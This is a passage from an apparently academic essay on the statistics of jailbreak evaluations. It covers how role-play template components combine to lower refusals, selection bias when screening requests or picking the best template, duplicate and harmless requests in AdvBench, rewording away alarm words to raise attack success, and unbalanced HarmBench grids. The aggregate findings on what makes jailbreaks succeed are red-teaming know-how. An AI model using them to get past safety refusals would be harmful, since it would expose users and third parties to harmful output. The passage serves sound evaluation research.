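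The negative interaction may largely be a ceiling effect. In the first three models, the persona plus either of the other parts already produced about 50 per cent compliance, which left less room for a further gain. Converting those three-model averages to log-odds gives an interaction of +1.3 without the persona and −0.2 with it. The other two parts therefore reinforce each other without the persona in both percentage points and log-odds, but the negative interaction with the persona almost disappears in log-odds. In percentage points, it was only −3.5 in the first three models, which implies about −26 in the fourth, Qwen3-14B, where compliance under the full template was 92 per cent.

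The suffix seems to affect the content of answers as well as how often models refuse. Models refused 24 per cent of requests whether the scenario was combined with a persona or with the suffix, but harmful compliance was 51 per cent with the persona and 66 per cent with the suffix. The suffix specifies what the model should produce, so it probably makes answers more concrete.

Sampling error in the four-model estimates is about two points either way, but the labels are a bigger worry. The judge marked 9,302 responses (16 per cent) as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had counted as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore calculated how far each result could shift if the doubtful labels were wrong in the most damaging way. The narrower bounds allow any response in the "everything else" category to count as harmful compliance or not, and the wider bounds also allow this for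 responses with uncertain labels.

| Result, in percentage points | Estimate | Narrower bounds | Wider bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to suffix | +38.4 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Suffix added to scenario | +53.7 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Persona added to both | +12.4 | +3.1 to +26.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Interaction without persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
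| Interaction with persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

Four of the five signs hold under the narrower bounds, but only the first two hold under the wider ones. The wider bounds are extreme because they require thousands of errors to all count against the result, but they show which findings depend on the judge. There is strong evidence that the scenario and the suffix each add a lot when the other is present. The evidence that they reinforce each other is weaker, and the evidence that the persona reverses this is the weakest.

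Each of the three parts still combines several elements. The suffix alone contains a task, a set of rules and output instructions, and the study doesn't show which of these matters. Splitting the parts further soon requires many versions, since each additional part doubles the number. A template with ten parts would need 1,024.

### A system message that changed with the template

The same study contains an easily missed confound. Before the eight-combination experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues compared plain requests with full templates on a larger set of 920 requests. Refusal rates ranged from 41 to 99 per cent for plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, and from 0 to 10 per cent with the templates.

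For three of the four models, however, the plain requests came with a short, generic system message and the templated requests did not, so the drop in refusals measures the combined effect of adding the template and removing the message. Chowdhury and colleagues disclose this in an appendix. The fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts had none in either condition. Its refusals still fell from 53 to 4 per cent on AdvBench and from 41 to 6 per cent on HarmBench, and a difference in system messages can't explain those drops.

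The eight-combination experiment held the system message fixed. Refusals in the first three models fell from 78.0 per cent for plain requests to 4.4 per cent for the full template, so the templates have a large effect of their own.

Subtracting one experiment's result from the other's would not isolate the effect of the system message, because too much else changed between them. The first experiment identified most refusals by matching phrases, and the second used a language model as judge on a smaller set of requests. The difference was large for Gemma, which refused 53 per cent of plain AdvBench requests in the first experiment and 99 per cent in the second, with no system message in either. To measure the message's effect, a researcher would have to cross it with the template, sending both plain and templated requests with and without the message.

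### Other combinations and other attacks

The role-play study covers one family of templates. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations more broadly, testing all 132 ordered pairs of twelve transformations on 520 AdvBench requests and three models. A language model rewrote the prompt at each step, and classifiers then checked whether both transformations were still recognisable in the final text.

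When two transformations were combined, the finished prompt often did not contain both, because the second rewrite erased the first or the first left text that the second couldn't work with. Depending on the model, only 5 to 14 per cent of the pairs kept both transformations in enough prompts and also succeeded more often than either transformation alone. No pair improved on its components in all three models. A dataset's label for a prompt may therefore list a transformation that the prompt no longer contains, so researchers who combine transformations should check the finished prompts before crediting an effect to any part.

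The figure of 5 to 14 per cent doesn't count interactions in the statistical sense, because a pair can beat both its components even when their interaction is negative. Suppose two transformations each succeed on 10 per cent of requests, both together succeed on 15 per cent, and plain requests never succeed. The pair beats each component, but the interaction is negative because adding their separate effects would give 20 per cent. The comparison also has a selection problem, because Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only on requests where both transformations survived, but calculated the single rates on all 520. If the transformations tend to survive on easier requests, a pair can appear stronger than its components when it isn't.

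An ingredient whose effect has been measured well in one kind of attack may not matter in another. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, crossed 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods and tested them on five open-weight models. They trained small classifiers to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it replied. For attack methods included in the training data, the best classifiers were more than 80 per cent accurate on three models and at least 70 per cent on the other two, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

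The classifiers did much worse on new attacks. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70 per cent, and in many cases worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning and for which all the classifiers transferred better.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Alternatively, the classifiers may have learned to recognise each method and how often it succeeded, which would help them with familiar methods but not new ones. Under either explanation, a pattern that predicts success across the templates in a crossed dataset may describe only those templates, so a finding about what makes role-play work needs a separate test before anyone applies it to encoding or translation. Kirch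 and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may still share features that their classifiers failed to detect.

### Is a templated request still the same request?

A template may change what a request means even when the words stay the same, which weakens the main argument for crossing, that it holds the request constant while the template changes. In a plain request, the user asks for help doing something. When the same words appear inside a fictional frame, the user may be asking for a scene in which a character does it, and inside an analytical frame, for a report on how someone else did it. A model that refuses the plain request and accepts the fictional version is not necessarily inconsistent, because these may be two different requests, the second with more legitimate uses.

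A template can also change what the model infers about the user. A professional persona suggests a user with training and a legitimate reason to ask, while a template about a security exercise may suggest that the conversation is a test. If the model then complies, the cause could be either the role-play or that inference.

Political scientists call the condition that fails here information equivalence. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied experiments that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail at random. In their main example, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and then said whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

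In the simplest version, the word "democracy" also changed what respondents believed about the rest of the scenario. They thought a democratic country was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, and their beliefs differed on every background characteristic that Dafoe and colleagues measured. Any of these beliefs could also reduce support for an attack. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the description itself implies the extra information.

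Two versions of a text are information equivalent with respect to a background feature if both leave the reader with the same beliefs about it. If Z is the version of the text and B is the reader's belief about the feature, this means B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader. When this fails, the difference in responses still measures the effect of changing the text, but it may not measure the effect of the one attribute the researcher meant to change.

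Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling respondents to think about the situation in the abstract had no effect. Stating background details, such as the country's alliances and trade, reduced differences in respondents' beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not in their other beliefs. The most effective remedy was to make the attribute depend on chance within the story. Respondents read that an assassination attempt on the leader of a fragile democracy had either failed or led to a military takeover. Both versions gave the same description of the country before the attack, so respondents had less reason to draw different conclusions about its wealth or religion.

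All three designs led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't always overturn a result, although a researcher can't know whether it has without checking.

The problem can arise even if a language model doesn't hold beliefs as a person does, as long as its replies depend on cues about the user and the situation. Red-teamers could borrow what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test, in which the experimenter asks about background features that the experiment is supposed to leave unchanged. In each template, the tester would replace the harmful request with a neutral question, such as whether the user is likely to be a professional or whether the text is fiction. Different answers across templates would indicate a possible confound, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that the templates are equivalent,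 because what a model reports about the user may not be what influences its refusals.

The other remedies transfer less well. A tester could state the same facts about the user in every condition, including the baseline, but this covers only the facts the tester thinks of. A prompt could say that a random draw assigned the persona, but the extra sentence would also change the template. Dafoe and colleagues note a similar difficulty with surveys, where describing the chance event may change the effect under study.

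### Controls for the rest of the bundle

A benign request in the same template is a useful control. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request by hand, keeping its topic, grammatical form and output format but removing the harmful aim. If both requests produce similar output in the template, the harmful request can't be the only source of that output.

Their results suggest that this was partly the case. On 258 AdvBench pairs, they compared responses to the scenario and suffix of two templates, a military briefing and a security exercise. The judge found harmful compliance in 74 to 96 per cent of responses to the harmful requests, depending on the model, and harmful content in 32 to 43 per cent of responses to the benign ones. The scenario and suffix may therefore have prompted some harmful material that the request did not ask for. In a dataset containing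 only harmful requests, all of this material would count as a successful attack on the request.

The benign requests also show whether the template interferes with ordinary answers. With the security-exercise version, Llama-3.1-8B gave useful help on only 14 per cent of them, and 57 per cent of its answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. A low refusal rate under this template is therefore a poor guide to how well the model followed the user's request.

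These comparisons depend on the benign requests being benign, but nobody independently validated them. Chowdhury and colleagues found one counterpart that was still harmful and another that was malformed. Leaving out both pairs barely changed the results, and neither pair was in the set used for the eight-combination experiment. But this doesn't rule out faults in the remaining pairs, and some of the harmful content attributed to the template could come from other counterparts that kept part of the original aim.

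Adding neutral text can control for another part of a template, its length. *Rift* (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when role-play instructions told it to lie. The role-play prompts were longer, and the measure of activity was known to rise with length. Adding neutral filler to the honest prompts raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, against 0.238 for the lying prompts, so length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. The paper attributes the rest to deception, but the role-play prompts also differed in content, which filler does not control for. A truthful role-play of the same length would be a closer comparison.

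Adding filler can change more than a prompt's length. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) splits harmful aims into fragments and scatters them through unrelated text from books, at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The aim and the final question stay fixed, but longer text also moves the fragments further apart, so a change in refusals could come from the length or from the difficulty of combining the fragments. Placing the fragments side by side within the same amount of filler would separate the two effects.

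For templates that span several messages, the equivalent of filler is an ordinary exchange. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model is more likely to accept a request after refusing a larger one. The smaller request appears in identical words under four conditions: by itself, after the larger request, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a refused request on a different topic. The harmless question controls for any previous exchange, and the unrelated request controls for having just refused something. If compliance rises only after the related larger request, the step down in size is a much more plausible cause.

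The last control is to write several versions of each template. With only one version, researchers can't separate the effect of a type of attack from the effect of its wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether models respond differently when the user claims legal authority, for example as a lawyer. Surprisingly, the claim made models refuse more often. The researchers then rewrote two of the introductions that made this claim, keeping the length and style similar, and tested them on the category of requests that models refused most. Refusals stayed well above the level without any introduction, which supports the view that the claim of authority mattered and not just its phrasing.

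The size of the effect was less stable. On Llama, rewording changed the count by only one refusal in 200. On Apertus, another open-weight model, rewording the lawyer introduction raised refusals from 34 to 57 (17 to 28.5 per cent). Since rewording one template moved the rate by 11.5 points, a gap of that size between a single role-play text and a single authority text could be due entirely to wording. With several texts of each type, a researcher can compare the gap between types with the spread within each type, and report a difference only if the gap is clearly larger.

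## How does the choice of requests and templates bias the result?

A template can't show any effect on a request that the model already answers in plain form, so researchers building a crossed dataset have a good reason to drop such requests. They have a similar reason to prefer templates that have worked before. But if they choose requests and templates based on a model's responses, they are selecting partly on chance results that won't repeat in the test itself.

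### Screening requests by the model's response

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 harmful requests. Sent in plain form, half of them get a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. The tester sends each request once, keeps the ones the model refuses, and sends those again unchanged.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Requests | Expected refusals on first try | Harmful answers on second try |
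|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 170 |

The model answers 170 of the 700 requests, or 24 per cent, although it refused all of them the first time. If the tester uses the first round as the baseline, the baseline answer rate is zero by construction, and a template that has no effect will seem to have turned 24 per cent of the model's refusals into answers.

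The model had a 50% chance of refusing each of the 250 requests from the second group. It happened to refuse all of them the first time, and the next time it answered half of them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The size of the error depends on how much the requests differ and how random the responses are. If m is the average success rate of the original list and v is the variance of the success rates across requests, the kept requests succeed on the second try at a rate of m − v/(1 − m). Here the rate is 0.30 − 0.04/0.70, or 0.24. If the model gave the same response to a request every time, the rate would be zero and the screening would cause no error.

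The tester can avoid this bias by screening on one set of responses and measuring the baseline on a fresh set. In this example, the fresh baseline and the useless template both score 24 per cent, so the measured effect is correctly zero. Requiring more refusals does not solve the problem. If the tester keeps only requests that the model refuses five times in a row, about 311 remain, and 12 per cent of them still succeed on the sixth try. Nearly all of the remaining requests also come from the first group, so the stricter screening changes the kind of request in the dataset.

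The same mistake can make a defence look more effective than it is. If a developer adds a useless filter and resends the 300 requests that succeeded on the first try, only 43 per cent will succeed again, and the filter will seem to have stopped more than half of them.

Real refusals are less random than in this example, but random enough to matter. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's replies are). Each reply was labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests did not get the same label every time. Counting partial answers as refusals reduces the average share of inconsistently labelled requests from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

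For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label for that request 92.5 per cent of the time. At a fixed temperature, agreement with the majority of five responses ranged from 98.7 per cent at the lowest setting to 90.3 per cent at the highest. Some of this variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 requests at the lowest temperature, and the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for nine of the requests. A tester who screens requests on one graded response is therefore selecting partly on random variation in both the model's responses and the judge's labels.

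Screening can also change the mix of topics. Larsen found that copyright requests were by far the least stable category, with 89 per cent falling below the study's stability threshold, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests. A one-try screen would remove many copyright requests and keep others that the model often answers.

Careful researchers have missed this problem before, in image recognition. The team that built a second version of the ImageNet test set matched its images to the originals by selection frequency, the share of annotators who thought an image fitted its label. Only about ten annotators rated each image, so some images were included because their ratings were too high by chance. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) collected new ratings and found that the original ones became biased once the team used them to select images.

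### Screening with the models under test

A fresh baseline corrects the estimate for the model that did the screening, but it does not make comparisons with other models fair. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can solve. A panel member's effect on which questions are kept can never raise its own score on them. Its answer only matters when the number of other members who solved the question is exactly the maximum allowed. The question is then kept if the member failed it and removed if the member solved it.

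Using archived results from a coding benchmark, Li estimated that belonging to a panel of eight lowered a model's score by about four percentage points. When Li scored the models on answers in a second prompt format, not used in the selection, the estimate fell to 1.2 points. So part of the original drop was luck, but part of it carried over to the second format because the panel had removed questions that suited its members.

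The same algebra applies to harmful requests if we replace "solved" with "answered". A model used to choose the seed requests will tend to look safer on them than a model that wasn't, because the dataset's makers discarded requests it answered. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raised a similar concern that language tests filtered to be hard for one model may be unfairly hard for others built on the same pretrained model.

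An alternative is to read the requests and drop those that are harmless, rather than those that a model answered. This distinction also matters for current practice because the MLCommons benchmark screens its seeds too.

### Picking the best template

Choosing the template with the highest success rate creates the same error in the other direction. Suppose 16 templates each succeed half the time, and a tester tries each on 50 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The highest of 16 independent rates is on average about 1.77 standard errors too high, so the "best" template seems to succeed about 62 or 63 per cent of the time.

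Economists call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers options that really differ:

expected inflation = k × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of each measured rate, s is the standard deviation of the true rates, and k depends on the number of options (about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16). If the true rates of the 16 templates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the inflation would fall from 12.5 points to about four. With 400 requests instead of 50, it would be about half a point. Only errors that differ between templates count towards e, because a hard set of requests that lowers every template's score equally doesn't affect which template scores highest.

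Repeatedly editing a template against the same requests makes the problem worse. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for ordinary classification and maths tasks, four versions at a time, and keep the best version whenever it beat the current one. When every round used the same 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Adjusting a jailbreak template until it does well on a fixed list of requests is much the same procedure.

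Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers use "attack success rate" both for the best template's success rate on the requests used to choose it and for its rate on new requests. Only the second rate describes what an attacker can expect from the template in future. Both rates tend to rise with the number of templates tried, so researchers who report a best template should also report how many they tested.

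The remedy is again fresh data, but what it removes depends on what is fresh:

- new responses to the same requests remove the luck of individual replies;
- new requests also remove the advantage of a template that happened to suit the first list; and
- new models are needed to show that the template doesn't just suit the model on which its makers developed it.

In Chang and colleagues' study of 150 models, the top template often changed between models that differed only in their pretraining run.

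The fresh set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

When there are no spare requests, a statistical correction can help. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew small samples of tasks from a leaderboard and picked the winner of each. They measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set, then scaled that excess down to estimate the inflation on the full set. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population,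 which is doubtful for many lists of harmful requests.

### Jailbreak Distillation

Some datasets are built by deliberately selecting prompts that succeed. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) wanted a benchmark that would expose failures in many models without running resource-intensive attacks on each one. They used four automated attack methods to rewrite 200 HarmBench requests, targeting four small open-weight models. They then ranked the resulting prompts by how many of the four models each one jailbroke, and kept the top 500. Like most of the attacks in HarmBench, these prompts aren't strictly templates, but the selection problem is the same.

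The 500 selected prompts succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on ten models that were not used to select them, compared with 53.1 per cent for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. This is good evidence that the selected prompts are more effective, since luck on the development models would not have carried over to other models.

In a wider test, 10 of 13 held-out models had higher success rates than the average of the four development models. However, one development model, Llama 2 7B Chat, is unusually cautious and lowers that average, which weakens the comparison.

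Zhang and colleagues also looked for bias towards the model families they used. They rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama models and then without the Gemma model, each time rescoring two held-out models from the excluded family. All four success rates fell, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. Any advantage from belonging to the same family therefore seems small here. The test can't rule out a bias shared by all four development models, which are open-weight and have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

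The figure of 81.8 per cent is a valid measure of how often prompts that beat these four models also beat others, but not of how well the four attack methods work. The random sample is a better guide to that, and its success rate is almost 30 points lower. Plain HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time, so a reader who took the selected prompts as typical would put the gain from these attacks at 63 points instead of 35.

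The selection also changed which requests were in the benchmark. The random sample included 95 per cent of the 200 requests, but the top 500 prompts included only 77.5 per cent, leaving out 45. These are likely to be the ones the development models resisted best. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) described the same effect in language tests, where keeping only the items a model fails can remove from the test whole skills that the model has mastered.

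Zhang and colleagues offer a balanced version that keeps all 200 requests by taking the best prompts for each in turn. It succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time on the held-out models, so about 20 of the 29 points gained by selection don't depend on dropping requests. The other nine appeared only when selection could favour easier requests. The balanced version was also better at telling models apart, with non-overlapping confidence intervals for the success rates of 84 per cent of pairs of models, compared with 71 per cent for the top 500 prompts. The top 500 probably separated fewer pairs because prompts that break almost every model leave little room for differences.

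### Duplicate and harmless requests

Even without screening, a list of requests may be less varied or less harmful than its length and title suggest. AdvBench has 520 requests, and many of the studies described so far draw on it. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared these requests using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. More than 45 per cent of the requests were near-identical to at least one other at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means the same representation. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

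Golchin and Wetter grouped AdvBench requests that were near-duplicates in meaning, at a threshold of 0.9, and kept one from each group, which left 207. Larsen removed duplicates by comparing spelling instead and kept 491. Most of the repetition in AdvBench therefore seems to consist of the same few aims in different words, which a comparison of spelling doesn't detect.

Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of independent requests that would give an equally precise estimate. If each group contains g requests and responses within a group have correlation r, a list of n requests is equivalent to about n / (1 + (g − 1)r) independent ones. AdvBench's 520 requests fall into 207 groups, an average of 2.5 per group. They would be equivalent to about 296 independent requests if r were 0.5, and 207 if r were 1. With r at 1 and a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard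 error would be 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 520 independent requests. Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further, and an aim with ten near-copies also counts ten times in every template's average.

Duplicates can also make held-out requests less effective at correcting for selection bias. If a tester picks the best template on half of AdvBench and scores it on the other half, many requests in the second half will be near-copies of ones in the first. The tester should group requests that share an aim and keep each group in the same half.

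Harmless requests cause a different error. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test 16 types of content restricted by AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models answered from 31 per cent (Llama 2 7B Chat) to 52 per cent (Vicuna 7B) of the requests, and 80 to 94 per cent in some categories.

Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests behind that figure with the OpenAI policy they were meant to test. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two did not break it on any reasonable reading. Many requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, so it could say yes without producing any harmful material. The high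 success rate is therefore poor evidence of a weakness in the models.

Harmless requests raise every success rate, but they can make a template's effect look smaller. Suppose a template raises success on truly harmful requests from 10 to 60 per cent, and a fifth of the list is harmless requests that the model always answers. The baseline becomes 28 per cent and the template's rate 68, so a gain of 50 points shrinks to 40. Dropping every request that the model answers would bring back the error from screening and remove harmful requests that the model wrongly answers. Checking each request against the written policy avoids both problems.

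### Alarm words

Golchin and Wetter also argue that the requests in these datasets are too blatant. Many contain "triggering cues", words and phrases with openly negative associations that they think real attackers would rarely use. To test whether models were refusing the words or the aims behind them, they had a language model remove the cues from the requests but keep the harmful purpose. They then compared success rates on ten models for each dataset.

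| Dataset | Requests tested | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues largely drive refusals. Their results show that a low success rate on the original requests doesn't mean a model will refuse the same aims when they are worded differently. But they don't show that the alarm words made the difference, because the rewording could also change a request's setting. The rewording is a bundled treatment, like the role-play templates that Chowdhury and colleagues separated into components.

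The grading criteria also changed. An original request counted as a success if the answer was unsafe, but a reworded request counted only if the answer was both unsafe and practical. This extra condition can only have lowered the success rates for reworded requests. However, the judge also had different instructions for deciding what was unsafe, and the model that wrote the rewordings graded the answers. Grading seems unlikely to explain most of the 69 to 85 point rise, but it makes the exact size of the rise uncertain.

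Separating the effect of words from that of setting would take four versions of each request: the original, one with only the words changed, one with only the setting changed, and one with both changed. The same judge, using the same instructions, would have to grade the responses to all four. Larsen found that plain requests with obviously harmful keywords got more consistent responses. This is only weak evidence about words alone, because the correlation was 0.18 and could reflect the topics in which those words appear.

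Alarm words are a particular problem for crossed datasets because some templates, such as ciphers and translations, remove them. If a model refuses blatant English wording, either template may succeed just by making the wording less obvious. Its measured effect would then depend on how blatantly the makers worded the seeds, and might be much smaller for an attacker who began with a neutral request. A tester could check this by crossing each template with a blatant and a neutral version of every seed, both in the same setting.

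### Requests that fit the templates

Makers of crossed datasets have to choose requests that work inside every template. This favours short, self-contained requests and leaves out aims that depend on a particular victim, a long document or several rounds of conversation. The resulting grid may have no missing cells and still cover only requests that were easy to insert.

Leaving requests out changes the mix. One template's lead over another across all the intended requests is a weighted average of its lead on the kept requests and its lead on the excluded ones. Li uses this calculation to find how large a difference between the templates on the excluded requests would reverse the comparison.

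Suppose 40 per cent of the intended requests were excluded because they didn't fit the format, and template A leads template B by 20 points on the rest. B would lead overall only if it led by more than 30 points on the excluded requests. If only 10 per cent were excluded, B would have to lead by more than 180 points on them, which is impossible, so A would still lead overall.

This calculation requires knowing what share was excluded. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks in other fields, such as recommendation and search, and could measure that share in seven of them, where it ranged from 20 to 99.97 per cent. For a red-teaming dataset, the makers would need to describe the population of requests they had in mind and report how many candidates they considered, which ones they dropped and why. If models' responses influenced the choice, Li recommends naming those models, stating the selection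 rule, and reporting their results separately from other models'.

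## What happens when cells are missing or unequal?

A crossed design controls for the request only if testers send the same requests through every template. But many grids have empty cells or unequal numbers of responses per cell, which statisticians call unbalanced designs. A template's raw success rate then depends partly on which requests testers paired with it.

### A better template with a lower success rate

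Suppose template A succeeds on 60 per cent of easy requests and 30 per cent of hard ones, while template B succeeds on 50 per cent of easy requests and 20 per cent of hard ones. A tester tries each template 100 times, but uses mostly hard requests for A and mostly easy requests for B.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
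| Template B | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

B leads by 8 points overall, although A is 10 points better on both easy and hard requests. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur without an interaction, as it does here, since A's lead is the same for both types of request. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't remove it.

One remedy is to average the cells with equal weight. A then scores 45 per cent and B 35, which gives A its 10-point lead. Another is regression adjustment, which fits an equation with a template effect and a request effect to all 200 responses. It also gives A a 10-point lead.

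Equal weighting and regression can disagree when template A's lead over template B varies by type of request. Suppose A leads by 20 points on easy requests, where each template has 50 responses, and trails by 10 points on hard requests, where A has 5 responses and B has 20. Equal weighting puts A ahead by 5 points. Regression weights each type of request by the product of the two templates' counts divided by their sum, which is 25 for easy requests and 4 for hard ones, so it puts A ahead by 16. Giving more weight to the cells with the most data makes the estimate more precise, but it means the number of tests determines how much each type of request counts.

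Analysis of variance, the traditional test of whether a factor matters, has the same ambiguity. It credits each factor with a "sum of squares", the amount of variation in the results that the factor explains, and there are three common ways to calculate it:

- Type I credits factors in the order the researcher enters them. With the template first, it tests whether the raw averages differ (36 against 44 per cent). With the request first, it tests what the template adds after allowing for the request.
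- Type II tests whether the template matters after allowing for the request, assuming that the two don't interact.
- Type III tests whether the equally weighted averages differ (45 against 35 per cent), with or without an interaction.

Type I, II and III sums of squares all agree in a balanced grid. In an unbalanced one, two researchers can get different answers from the same data because R's standard function uses Type I and SPSS uses Type III by default. In the example above, all three types give the template a sum of squares of 0.32 if the template is entered first for Type I. But Type I reflects an 8-point lead for B, and the other two reflect a 10-point lead for A. A sum of squares doesn't show the direction of a difference, so readers also need the estimated difference.

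Type III tests also require data in every cell. If a cell is empty, the equally weighted average can't be calculated. Software may still print a result, but the comparison it tests will depend on which cells are filled.

### A reversal in published averages

The same problem affects comparisons across models. *HarmBench* reports an average success rate of 52.7 per cent for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks, and 48.3 per cent for TAP-Transfer, which reuses prompts developed against GPT-4. But the AutoDAN average covers only 21 open-weight models, while the TAP-Transfer average also includes eight closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on which TAP-Transfer had a much lower success rate.

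On the 21 models tested with both attacks, TAP-Transfer averages 54.4 per cent, ahead of AutoDAN. This lead depends on a single model, a defence that the HarmBench team trained. Without that model, the two attacks are within 0.2 points of each other. The reported gap of more than four points therefore comes from the missing cells, and there is no good evidence that either attack is stronger on these models.

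### How sparse is the HarmBench grid?

HarmBench's human jailbreaks are a more extreme case. The version that Chang and colleagues used has 91 templates, 300 requests and 1,212 prompts. A full grid would have 27,300 cells, so the prompts fill 4.4 per cent of them, or about 13 cells per template and four per request.

Most of the empty cells were there before Chang and colleagues removed any prompts. Judging from what they removed, the original set had about 1,500 prompts across 114 templates, with five prompts per request, so it filled only 4.4 per cent of its grid.

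If requests were assigned to templates at random, two templates with 13 requests each would share 0.6 requests on average. More than half of all pairs would share none, so they couldn't be compared on the same request. Suppose request difficulty has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the variation left after accounting for template and request effects has a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two templates' raw averages would then have a standard error of about 13 points. Adjusting for the requests would reduce it to about 7, and testing both templates on all 300 requests would reduce it to about 1.

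### When can an additive model fill the gaps?

An additive model, which has template and request effects but no interaction, can compare two templates that share no request if other templates connect them. If templates A and C were both tested on one request, and C and B on another, the model estimates A's lead over B by adding A's lead over C to C's lead over B.

When cells are missing, comparing all the templates requires a connected grid, in which a chain of shared request types links every template to every other. Suppose a dataset pairs role-play templates only with fraud requests and cipher templates only with malware requests. Raising every role-play effect by 10 points and lowering every fraud effect by 10 points leaves the predictions for all filled cells unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether role-play is stronger than ciphers, however many responses each cell holds.

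A connected grid of 91 templates and 300 requests needs at least 390 filled cells, one fewer than the number of templates and requests combined. The HarmBench set has about three times as many, and a grid with that many cells filled at random would almost certainly be connected.

Researchers can calculate template effects when the cells are connected, but the results can still be wrong. In the earlier crossover example, template A succeeded on 80 per cent of X requests, and template B succeeded on 30 per cent of X requests and 50 per cent of Y requests. Suppose nobody had tested A on Y requests. The three remaining cells are connected, and B does 20 points better on Y than on X. The additive model therefore predicts that A will also do 20 points better on Y, at 100 per cent, but its true success rate there is 20 per cent. The model fits the three observed cells perfectly, so the researcher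 couldn't detect the error from the data.

If more cells are filled than the minimum needed to fit the model, researchers can test it by leaving some results out, fitting it to the rest and checking its predictions against the results they left out. This test works for empty cells that resemble the filled ones. But if a type of template never appears with a type of request, the prediction for that combination is pure extrapolation.

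### Why cells go missing

Some grids are incomplete because testing every combination would cost too much. Others lose cells along the way, for several reasons:

- A transformation fails, as often happened when Bugnot and colleagues combined two of them.
- The prompt is too long. Chang and colleagues dropped 64 prompts that left too little room for a reply, all of them human jailbreaks. Five templates seem to have disappeared completely at this stage, which at about 13 prompts each would account for nearly all of the 64.
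- The model has seen the prompt before. The same study removed 18 of the 114 templates because at least one of their prompts overlapped with the models' training data.
- A filter blocks the exchange. *HarmBench* notes that the Claude and Gemini services it tested had filters that users couldn't remove, so it couldn't measure the models on their own.
- The reply is incoherent. Chang and colleagues excluded replies that failed a check for repetition or for echoing the prompt.
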